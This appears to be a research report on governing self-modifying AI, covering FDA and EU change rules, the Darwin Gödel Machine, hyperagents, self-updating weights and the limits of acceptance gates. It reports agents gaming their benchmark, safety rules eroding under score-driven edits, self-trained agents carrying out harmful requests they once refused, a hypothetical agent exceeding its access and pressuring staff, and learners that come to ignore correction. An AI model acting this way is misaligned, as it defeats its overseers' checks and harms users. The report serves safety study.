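Few AI devices have a plan, though studies differ on the share. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found plans for 43 of them (5.4%), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%).

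*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Adding those 22 to the 28 from 2024 gives 50, already more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, which makes the figures harder to reconcile. The FDA's own records may be part of the problem, since its database and its summaries conflicted for 9 of the 34 devices.

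Most of the changes in the radiology plans are modest: retraining on new data, supporting more equipment, or optimising the algorithm. The public summaries did not describe continuous monitoring of performance, or how far performance would have to fall before the manufacturer retrained the model. The full plans, which are partly confidential, may contain more.

### Whether a device may update itself

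The FDA's guidance allows for changes that software implements automatically, which the agency also calls continuous learning, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. But the FDA promises only to consider plans for such updates, and in the webinar FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials urged manufacturers who want automatic updates to consult the agency before applying.

No authorised device appears to be publicly known to retrain itself and adopt the result without the manufacturer's approval. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for overseeing medical AI after sale, reports that marketed devices are generally locked, and that even changes within an authorised plan need controlled validation. One FDA category for radiology image-processing software explicitly excludes adaptive algorithms. The public summaries leave out so much that an exception could exist, but it would be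 unusual.

Automatic updates would also complicate the use of a locked test set, because the manufacturer would have to let the device's software run the test without exposing the answers to the training process. If each hospital's device learned from its own patients, each would also need test images from that hospital. The FDA accepts local versions in principle. In one of its examples, the manufacturer retrains ventilator software for particular sites, but validates the new model before installing it.

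### The European Union's rule

The EU AI Act deals with learning systems directly. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements, before it goes on sale. Medical AI generally counts as high-risk if the EU's device rules already require an outside body to assess it. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

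Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The feeding-tube plan would fit this rule fairly well, whether the manufacturer or the software itself retrained the model.

The Act also addresses feedback loops in systems that keep learning. If radiologists look most carefully at the images the software flags, they will find more misplaced tubes among those images than among the rest. A model that learned from their reports could rate the misplaced tubes it overlooks as more and more likely to be fine. Providers must reduce this risk as far as possible.

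The European rule is much less detailed than the American one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes. The EU's separate regulation on medical devices has no equivalent of substantial modification and handles changes mainly through the manufacturer's quality system and oversight by the outside assessor. A change that needs no new assessment under the AI Act could therefore still need one under the device regulation.

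As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its high-risk rules to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest, so the original date may no longer hold.

### Could an AI agent have such a plan?

A neural network's weights could never pass DO-178C's test for separate data files, because nobody can show that every permitted value is safe. The FDA's scheme avoids this problem by letting the weights change and requiring each new set to be tested before release. The plan fixes the purpose, the method and the minimum performance.

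Approving changes in advance works for the feeding-tube software because all it can do is flag an image or not, however much retraining changes its weights. It can't start reporting collapsed lungs unless someone adds that output. Its false-positive and false-negative rates therefore describe most of what could go wrong, provided the test images resemble those hospitals take.

A similar plan could cover an agent that fixes bugs in a company's billing software and can rewrite its own prompts and tools. Its developer could list the parts that may change, such as the search instructions and the order in which the agent runs tests. The plan could set a minimum repair rate on hidden tasks and forbid the agent from deleting customer records. As with the reactor's shutdown system, about 3,000 test tasks without a forbidden deletion would support a deletion rate below one in 1,000, but only on tasks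 like those tested.

This plan would allow some useful changes that nobody predicted. The agent might discover that it makes half as many errors when it writes a small program to check its own repairs. Nobody would have listed that method in advance, just as nobody listed the classifier's new weights, but the hidden tasks would measure the improvement. The plan would also have to put the tasks, the pass marks and the plan itself where the agent could not edit them.

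Other surprises would not fit. Suppose the agent learns to repair some faults faster by changing entries in the live customer database. Its score on the hidden tasks goes up, and it deletes nothing. But a wrong entry could charge thousands of customers twice, and the developer wrote no test for that because the agent had never accessed the live database. This resembles the patient monitor that began to predict instability, except that the monitor's manufacturer noticed the new ability before release.

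The developer could treat any new tool, account or type of task as outside the plan and send it to people for review. Access controls can enforce part of this rule, for instance by blocking the live database. The rule is harder to enforce when a few extra sentences in a prompt give the agent a new ability that uses permissions it already has. For example, an agent allowed to email progress reports could start using email to persuade staff to approve its repairs. To catch that, the developer would have to search each new version for abilities that nobody had thought to list, and no sensitivity figure exists for such a search.

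A plan of this kind could still save work on an agent that mostly gets faster, cheaper or more accurate at tasks its developer already tests. But if an agent is valuable because it finds new things to do, most of its valuable changes would need individual review.

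## AI agents that rewrite their own code and scaffolding

Researchers have built agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and control code. According to Ren and colleagues, such agents are moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. Most of them test each edit with an acceptance gate, which runs the edited agent on a set of tasks and keeps the edit if the score improves.

### The Gödel machine: proof before change

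*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a much stricter test for self-modification. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine runs a problem solver, which might control a robot, alongside a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what is known about its surroundings, and a utility function, a formula for success that also counts the cost of computing time. It generates possible rewrites and proofs until it can prove that

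*U*(rewrite now) > *U*(keep the code and go on searching)

The machine then makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher. The right-hand side covers every rewrite the searcher might find later, so the machine does not make a rewrite with a small gain when waiting would yield more.

Some proofs of this kind are easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to carry out, the machine can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating either utility. But some useful rewrites have no proof, or none short enough to find in time, so the machine can't make them.

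Like the arguments Rushby proposed for aircraft, the proof is reliable only if its assumptions are true. If the axioms described a room as empty when someone was in it, the machine could prove that a faster route was useful and then drive the robot into that person.

### Why working systems test instead

Nobody has axioms from which to derive what a language model will do with a new prompt or tool. Even an addition that looks helpful might do harm. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a testing tool that suits one setup and confuses the agent in another. They therefore replaced the proof with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a workable Gödel machine as out of reach before powerful language-model agents existed, and the Darwin Gödel Machine as a version that relaxes the proof requirement.

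The relaxed version provides much less assurance than a proof, because a benchmark score covers only the tasks in the benchmark, not every situation that fits the axioms.

The Darwin Gödel Machine works as follows:

1. The search starts with one coding agent, built from a frozen language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files.
2. An algorithm picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be picked.
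3. A language model reads the records of the parent's attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one new feature. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it usually attempts 50 more, and the strongest candidates attempt another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

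After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults. The first agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Current models score far higher, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

The full system outperformed two controls. In the first, the original agent made every edit, and progress soon tapered off. In the second, there was no archive and each agent edited the latest working version, so a bad edit hampered all later ones. The full system's best agent on SWE-bench descended from two agents that had scored worse than their parents. A gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected those two agents.

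The gains carried over to another model and another benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues switched the agents to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19% and the best scored 59.5%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its development.

None of these agents was deployed outside the experiment. If a developer froze the best one and released it, it would be what the FAA calls learned AI, despite its unusual development process.

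### Hyperagents: editing the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for proposing new features, and the agents could not change those instructions. This arrangement works for coding because an agent that gets better at fixing code also gets better at editing itself, which is not true of an agent that gets better at reviewing research papers.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore combined the part that performs tasks and the part that makes edits in one program, which could edit both. They ran each experiment five times and reported medians. The agents' accuracy in predicting conference decisions on test papers rose from 0 to 71%. The first agent scored zero because it did not answer in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning the format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for the task reached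 59%, and the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant.

Other tests examined whether the editing part had improved. The team froze the editing part from earlier runs and gave it 50 rounds to improve an agent that graded solutions to mathematics Olympiad problems. The agent's accuracy rose by 62 percentage points. With the original editing part, the median gain was zero. This is good evidence that a system can learn a better way of making edits and use it on a new kind of task, although the grading agent's accuracy started at zero because of its output format.

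The evidence that such improvements build on each other is much weaker. When the editing part could keep changing for 200 rounds, the system reached 64% with the earlier improvements and 61% without them, a difference that was again not significant. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

The rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments. It gives each agent the weight

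*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − *m*))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *α* is the agent's score, *m* is the average of the three highest scores, and *n* is its number of working offspring. If *m* is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.5 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.1. An agent that scores only 0.3 but has no offspring gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. In a side experiment the agents could rewrite this rule, starting from random choice. Their average score was 0.49, between 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the handwritten rule, but none of these differences was significant.

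### Safeguards that disappear without lowering the score

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied how an acceptance gate affects overlapping safety rules. In one of their two test environments, an agent handles several people's accounts and keeps notes of their passwords. In some tasks, a note contains the working password of someone other than the requester. The agent's prompt has four safeguards: every note names its owner, the agent compares a noted password with the requester's own, it checks the account after logging in, and it never acts on another person's account.

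The team measured password misuse for all 16 combinations of these safeguards. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of the first two alone was enough to keep misuse to at most 5% of trap tasks, so deleting one while the other remained did almost no visible harm. New misuse appeared in 1.6% of trap tasks after deletions that left the agent protected, compared with 42% after deletions that left it unprotected. A gate that checked four trap tasks would detect new misuse about 6% of the time after a deletion that left the agent protected.

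The team then ran 411 improvement loops under ten kinds of gate. In 393 of them, the team proposed deleting a random safeguard each round and recorded whether the gate allowed the deletion. The loops normally lasted eight rounds, and each test had 40 tasks, about four of them traps. The table shows results for five gates, with six password loops each. The margin is the smallest number of deletions that would leave the agent unprotected.

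| The gate accepts an edit if | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse after switching to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score rises | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| The score rises and the test's trap tasks show no new misuse | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| The score rises and 120 extra trap runs show no new misuse and a low overall rate | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| The score rises and the agent would stay protected without any one remaining safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
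| The gain in score is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Agents under the simplest gate lost safeguards without getting better at ordinary tasks. The final agents solved 36% of new ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the original, because most of the deletions had passed the gate by chance. A significance test blocks such deletions, which is why it did best here.

The significance test did much worse when the safeguards reduced task success. In the second environment, an agent clears out old computer files within a limited number of steps. With a limit of three steps, DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all the safeguards and 100% with none. The significance test then left 7 of 12 loops unprotected, because deleting safeguards produced real gains. More testing can make this worse. When one safeguard lowered task success by 15 percentage points, all six loops with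 20 tasks per test stayed protected, but all six with 40 tasks lost protection because the larger test was better at detecting the safeguard's effect on task success.

One remedy is to freeze the safety rules so that the agent can't change them. Freezing only the most important rule kept all six file-clearing loops protected and lowered task success by 5 percentage points. The gate that accounts for the loss of each remaining safeguard also kept all six protected, but it lowered task success by 35 points.

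The experiments show that common gates permit this kind of loss, but they don't measure how often it happens in practice, since the experimenters proposed most of the deletions themselves. The last column of the table is also close to a worst case, because the gap between the gates was only about 2.5 percentage points with stronger replacement models. Of the 177 predictions the team registered in advance, 113 held and 49 failed.

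### The same problem in safety equipment

Engineers know this problem from equipment with backups. Suppose a reactor's feed pipe has two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow, and each fails on one demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both valves fail together about once in 10,000 demands. If one valve sticks open, the other can still stop the flow and the plant records a successful shutdown, but the chance of failure has risen to one in 100. Engineers call the stuck valve a latent fault, and they find such faults by testing each valve separately.

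The gate in the fourth row of the table applies the same idea to an agent's prompt. So and colleagues also compare changing the model to a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several protections at once, as dirt in the pipe might jam both valves. The weaker model relied mainly on the notes that named their owners, so the remaining rules gave it little protection once those notes were gone.

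An improvement loop tends to delete the safeguards that reduce the agent's score the most, including ones that still work perfectly, whereas a valve is no more likely to stick when sticking would help the plant produce more. Valves are also easier to count than safeguards in a prompt. A safeguard may be half a sentence in a paragraph about something else, and it has to be identified before anyone can test the agent without it.

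### What a machine-checked gate proves

Soni (2026) tries to restore some proof in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*. Soni's agent software, Antahkarana, separates proposing an action from carrying it out. A control program evaluates each proposal and, if it approves, issues a single-use token for that exact action. The parts that act on the outside world reject any request without a valid token.

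A checking program went through all 291 reachable states of a simplified model of this arrangement and confirmed three properties: no action happens without a valid token, no action happens after a supervisor's stop order has taken effect, and no token works twice. Soni also made three deliberately faulty models to test whether the checker could detect a violation. It found one in each, in four, eight and five steps respectively.

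The paper's summary table lists six properties, INV-1 to INV-6, as checked over the same 291 states, but the detailed account covers only these three. The paper's six standing rules also include writing each acceptance test before the feature it covers. A model of tokens and actions cannot confirm that developers follow that rule.

A second model covers the acceptance gate for self-improvement. Over all 72 possible inputs, the gate met five conditions:

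- It accepts only a strict, verified gain that has also survived simulated attacks.
- The system proposing changes cannot edit the gate.
- People can undo each change in one step.
- The gate never relies only on out-of-date tests.
- It judges by externally checked answers, not by the model's confidence.

In a trial with a real model, accuracy on fresh questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate.

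These checks prove that the decision rule is sound if its inputs are true, but they don't verify the inputs. Deleting a resource-intensive but redundant safeguard could produce a strict, verified gain and survive attacks on the current model, because the other safeguards would still work. The deletion could therefore meet all five conditions, and being able to undo it would help only if somebody noticed the loss.

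Soni acknowledges several other gaps. The proofs cover small models of the control logic and exclude the learned component that scores how risky an action is. Replaying a million artificial action records through the first model revealed no mismatch, but this does not prove that the real program always matches the model. The trial was a single run, and Soni, the paper's only author, graded the system with its own test suite.

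Antahkarana can also tighten rules in its safety policy automatically, but only a person can loosen them. This makes sense only if refusing an action is harmless, which it would not be for an agent that dispatches ambulances.

### Readable edits and the limits of traceability

Aviation experts object to self-modifying code partly because it replaces a known, tested version and breaks the links from requirements to code. Agents that edit their scaffolding avoid part of this problem because people can read the edits. Zhang and colleagues kept a complete history of each agent's ancestors, code changes and test results. If the best agent caused damage, investigators could restore that exact version and look for the edit that introduced the fault.

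One edit in that history replaced the command for overwriting a whole file with one that replaces a single piece of text. The new command makes no change if the text is missing or appears more than once, and the agent wrote tests for both cases. A reviewer can follow the feature from proposal to code to tests, much as in an aircraft project. They can also see that the old command is gone and look for anything that still relied on it.

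An edit's effect on the language model's behaviour is harder to work out. So and colleagues ran an existing prompt optimiser, GEPA, three times on the password agent. All three final prompts kept the password rules word for word, so a reviewer who compared only those rules would have found no change. But two of the prompts had gained an instruction, in the template for notes, to log in with the stored passwords. This did no harm with the original model, but with a weaker one, those two agents misused passwords in 2 and 5 of 40 runs.

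### A score is not a requirement

Aircraft software that fails a requirement must be corrected, whereas a benchmark score only averages results over tasks. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent failed half its SWE-bench tasks, and its score does not show whether those failures were harmless or whether the agent deleted something important. As with the retrained pedestrian detector, the overall score can also improve even when the new version fails cases that the old one handled correctly.

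Developers can narrow this gap with pass-or-fail conditions, such as the billing agent's ban on deleting customer records, but they can't tell from a rising score that a condition is missing.

Scores are also noisy. If an agent solves half of 60 tasks, its score has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points. GEPA's prompts scored up to 22 points higher than the original prompt on the 27 tasks it used to choose between them, but about the same as the original on new tasks. Repeatedly selecting by a noisy score causes further problems, which also affect systems that retrain their weights.

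### Who controls the tests

DO-178C requires someone other than the author to carry out many of the checks on software at levels A and B. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that wrote the new editing command also wrote its tests, so the benchmark was the only outside check. The benchmark was not fully independent either, because the instructions for proposing features, reproduced in the appendix to *Hyperagents*, include its official tests and the agent's results on them. Those instructions asked for general improvements, but the gain on Polyglot is better evidence because nobody had used Polyglot to guide that run.

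The table shows which parts each system can change.

| Part | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it performs tasks | Yes, after a proof | Yes | Yes |
| How it decides what to edit | Yes, after a proof | No | Yes |
| How success is measured | Yes, after a proof | No | No |

A Gödel machine must prove that a change to its measure of success is useful by the old measure before making it, so allowing such changes is less reckless than it sounds. Someone else could check the proof without trusting the machine. A test score doesn't provide the same assurance if the agent could have altered the test. In one side experiment, a Darwin Gödel Machine agent raised its score by defeating the measurement instead of solving the problem.

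Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator and task data beyond the hyperagents' reach and withheld the final test tasks. These measures preserve a form of independence, even though the agents did nearly all the programming. The hyperagents also wrote notes about their own progress, including one that an edit had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of submissions. Such notes can help someone reviewing the system find a fault, but they can't replace results that the agent can't change.

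The same paper suggests letting future hyperagents adapt their own evaluation. Developers would then need a separate, fixed set of tests, because a rising score could otherwise mean either a better agent or an easier test.

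## AI models that update their own weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents rewrote the code around a language model but did not change the model's weights. Other systems also change the weights, and a reviewer cannot read a weight update the way they would read an edit to a program.

A made-up model with two weights shows how training on one kind of request can change the response to another. It gives each request the score

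*s* = *w*₁ × (asks for instructions) − *w*₂ × (mentions something dangerous)

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. The model helps if the score is above zero. With *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 1.5, a question about fixing a tap scores 1 and a question about making poison scores −0.5, so the model answers the first and refuses the second. Suppose developers then train it to answer household questions more readily, and this raises *w*₁ to 2. The question about poison now scores 0.5, and the model answers it, although the training data never mentioned poison.

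In a real language model, most answers depend on many of the same weights, and nobody can label one weight "instructions" and another "danger". An engineer doing an honest change impact analysis would therefore have to conclude that an update might affect anything the model does.

### A model that writes its own training data

Developers normally choose what a model trains on, but *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes a system, SEAL, that lets the model make part of that choice. SEAL has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. A standard procedure then fine-tunes the model on those statements, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. "Self-edit" is the paper's term for these statements, or for the training settings the model chooses in other tasks.

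To improve the model's self-edits, the outer loop tries five for each passage and trains the model to write more like the one that leads to the most correct answers.

The table shows the percentage of questions that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered correctly after different kinds of training.

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
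| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's statements, before outer-loop training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and statements from GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and SEAL's statements | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages is too small to mean much, but the gain from the outer loop is clear in both columns.

In a second test, which used visual puzzles, SEAL chose training settings such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. Its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before outer-loop training. The test had only eight puzzles with five attempts each, and the team had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

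People still controlled much of the process. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL fills in a fixed template and uses a fixed update procedure. People also supplied the questions that determined the reward. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a future version could write its own questions, which would let it learn from text that has no questions attached. That would raise the same problem as letting hyperagents adapt their own evaluation.

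### Forgetting earlier lessons

The team also tested SEAL in a simple form of online learning, updating its weights after each passage in a series and retesting it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on those earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned before.

A software team would catch such losses by rerunning its old tests after each change. SEAL's reward covered only the newest passage, so a self-edit that damaged older knowledge could still earn the maximum. The SEAL paper suggests penalising this damage. There would be time to check for it, because applying and evaluating one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds.

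*Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) describes a way to reduce forgetting during the update itself. Before training, the model generates new inputs from a few saved examples and records its own answers to them. The training procedure then scales down any part of the update that conflicts with those answers. In tests with five language models, this reduced forgetting more than existing methods, including on benchmarks that played no part in training. But preserving old answers is only desirable if they were right, and the method can directly protect only the behaviour that the generated inputs happen to elicit.

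### Editing weights without training

The most advanced successor of 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), uses no training. A model with 27 billion weights inspects them and writes short programs to change them. It may run itself 20 times to test ideas.

The model found that many of its answers never finished because it kept repeating itself. Across eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew the rest. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment does not show improvements building on one another. SEAL used different models and tasks, so its gains are not comparable with these.

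The best edit was an easy-to-read program that added 0.5 to one kind of setting throughout much of the network. A reviewer could confirm that the program did only this, but couldn't tell from it how the model's medical advice or refusals might change.

In another experiment, the team filled eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the model with random numbers, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The model found the damaged matrix and raised the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model, but it also altered 19 healthy matrices. When the team kept only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy rose to 55%. The model's tests had correctly shown that its changes together improved the copy, but not that the changes to the healthy matrices were harmful.

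A smaller model with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that its own tests did not support, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. In that version of the experiment, the model alone decided whether to submit. Even a crude acceptance check by someone else would have stopped this edit.

### How much safety agents lose

Accuracy tests would miss a model that gets better at its tasks but stops refusing dangerous ones. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for this loss of safety. One of the systems they tested was SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by generating its own practice tasks from its recent failures. After this training, SEAgent was less safe in most risk categories on RiOSWorld, a set of risky computer tasks.

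After self-training, the agent carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing websites. Earlier research had found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A comparison with an agent trained for equally long on tasks chosen by people would therefore help show how much of the loss came from the agent choosing its own tasks.

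Shao and colleagues also tracked Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. The model's safety score drifted down over 200 training steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Agents can also become less safe while their weights are frozen. The table includes results from Shao and colleagues and from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

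| System | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|

| SE-Agent, a separate coding agent | Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Coding agents reorganised by the optimiser AFlow | Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Web agent using GPT-4o | Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 37% | 51% |
| Web agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 17% | 22% |

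The rows use different models and tests, so they cannot show whether changing the workflow is more dangerous than changing memory.

Remembered experience makes a prompt longer, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether length alone explained the change in the two web agents. When they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the agents carried out 38% and 17% of harmful requests, almost the same as at the start, so the content of the memories caused the change. The memories came only from harmless tasks, but they mostly described how to get something done, which made the agents more inclined to act. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but made the agents refuse harmless requests as well.

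*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models as agents, comparing versions that could edit their instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical versions that could not. The self-editing agents completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison, but in every comparison they also had safety failures that their counterparts avoided. The researchers had revised the tasks to search for such failures, so the results show that self-editing can cause them, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

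Self-training might also make a model harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that takes corrections from people but gradually comes to give them less weight than its task reward. It could keep passing its tests while corrections had less and less effect on it. Wang and colleagues therefore want developers to test whether a model still responds to correction, and to reserve some of its capacity for doing so. Their evidence so far comes from theory and a small synthetic study.

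### When small error rates add up

If an acceptance gate wrongly accepts 1% of dangerous updates and its errors are independent, it has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of rejecting all of 300 dangerous updates, and so about a 95% chance of accepting at least one. If one update in ten is dangerous, the system would produce 300 dangerous updates in about 3,000 updates.

To keep the chance of any wrong acceptance below 1%, the gate could wrongly accept no more than about one dangerous update in 30,000. To show this with 95% confidence, developers would have to test the gate on about 90,000 dangerous updates without a mistake, according to the earlier rule for failure-free demands.

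In practice, errors are rarely independent. If the 300 updates are nearly identical, the gate may accept all of them or none. A system that retries after every rejection is in effect searching for updates that the gate wrongly accepts, and its success rate could rise well above 1%.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate could control this risk forever without halting progress. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts update number *n* if it is dangerous, and *t*ₙ the probability that it accepts the update if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

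∑δₙ < ∞ and ∑*t*ₙ = ∞

A gate that decides which updates a model may make to its own weights has to meet two conditions over an unlimited series of updates. The total risk of accepting unsafe updates must stay finite, and the expected number of safe updates accepted must grow without limit. A gate with a constant 1% error rate fails the first condition because the risk adds up with each update. Rejecting every update meets the first condition but fails the second.

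A gate could meet the first condition by becoming stricter over time. If δₙ = 0.01/*n*², for example, the total is only about 0.016. But Theorem 1 shows that a gate that sorts updates by their measured features then fails the second condition. For constants *C* and β, with β between 0 and 1,

*t*ₙ ≤ *C*δₙ^β

If δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p* for some *p* above 1, β can be close enough to 1 that the right-hand side also has a finite sum. The gate then eventually almost stops accepting safe updates.

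The proof assumes that a dangerous update could show any features that a safe one shows. It also assumes that the weights can vary continuously and that the mix of proposals stays the same over time, although Scrivens gives a weaker version for changing proposals. The theorem does not cover risks that shrink very slowly, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), and a gate with such risks might meet both conditions.

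Theorem 4 reaches the same conclusion by a different method. According to Theorem 3, no bound of this form can have a larger exponent than the one Scrivens derives, but the proof has a gap. It relies on a bell-curve example in which the acceptance rate falls faster than the bound, so a larger exponent would also fit. Theorem 1 does not depend on Theorem 3.

### Do the theorems fit real systems?

Theorem 5 is more practical because it covers a limited number of updates, *N*, with a total risk budget *B*. If the gate's measurements follow bell curves, the most safe updates it can expect to accept is

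*U* = *N* Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + Δ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Δ is the distance between the average safe and average dangerous measurements, in standard deviations. The formula gives the following acceptance rates for the best possible gate:

| Dangerous updates wrongly accepted | Safe updates accepted if Δ = 1 | Safe updates accepted if Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 95% |
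| 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 23% |

With 10,000 updates and a budget of 1, a gate with Δ = 1 accepts at most about 33 safe updates. Scrivens contrasts this with 5,000 for a gate based on proof, a figure that assumes the proof succeeds half the time. But at Δ = 4, the ordinary gate could accept about 6,100. How much the limit matters in practice therefore depends on how well the gate separates safe updates from dangerous ones.

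In the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), measured Δ was below 0.1 for three simulated robots. All 18 gates in the main test failed the two conditions. But most of these gates judged an update from the weights or from summaries such as their average size, without running the new controller. A developer's gate would normally run the updated model on test tasks. When Scrivens tried three other gates that simulated each controller briefly, they still wrongly accepted 17 to 54 updates in 200 steps. With full simulations, two of the three made no wrong acceptances, but full simulation requires the heavy computation that a gate is meant to avoid.

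The framework leaves out some things that would help a real developer. The total risk could stay finite at a constant error rate if dangerous proposals became rare quickly enough. A developer can also withdraw a bad update, whereas Scrivens counts any wrong acceptance as a failure, however briefly it lasts. But the framework overstates the benefit of updates, because it counts every accepted safe update as useful, even one that improves nothing.

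### A region where every update is safe

Scrivens also gives a construction that avoids the limit, in Theorem 2. Start with weights θ₀ that engineers have verified, and let *m* be the safety margin, such as a robot's smallest distance from an obstacle. Let *L* be the most that the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in the weights. The gate accepts new weights θ only if

‖θ − θ₀‖ < *m*/*L*

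This condition describes a ball around the verified weights. For any weights inside it, the robot's path shifts by less than *m*, so the robot cannot hit an obstacle in the situations that engineers verified. One simulated robot had 240 weights, a margin *m* of 0.326 and an estimated *L* of 44.57, which gives a radius of about 0.0073. The gate accepted 500 updates in a row, and all of them were safe.

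Accepting only updates inside the ball is also an accept-or-reject rule. Theorem 1 does not apply to it because the ball contains only safe updates, so the overlap assumption is false there. DO-178C applies the same idea to parameter data.

However, the updates must be tiny. The 500 accepted updates were about 30 times smaller than those given to the other gates. At the larger size, fewer than one in a million would have fallen inside the ball.

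A system can change its weights further by chaining balls together. When the weights near the edge of one ball, engineers verify them and draw another ball around them. In one simulation, a robot arm's weights moved about 17 times the first radius this way, and the arm performed better. In a version with obstacles, the arm moved closer to them as it improved, and the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001. One of the five runs also accepted six dangerous updates, although the rule should have accepted none. The ball's guarantee holds only if *L* is large enough, and here Scrivens had estimated *L* from samples. Scrivens also calculated bounds analytically for simple controllers with up to 17,408 weights.

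### What small adapters and norm limits provide

Engineers could check every permitted value in the adaptive roll controller with one line of algebra because they had an equation for the aircraft and a limit on its behaviour. Language-model developers have two common ways to restrict an update, but neither provides both such an equation and such a limit.

The first is a small adapter. Training leaves a large weight matrix *W* unchanged and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it, giving *W* + *PQ*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains nearly 17 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 4 has about 33,000. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, and storing every version for investigators takes little space.

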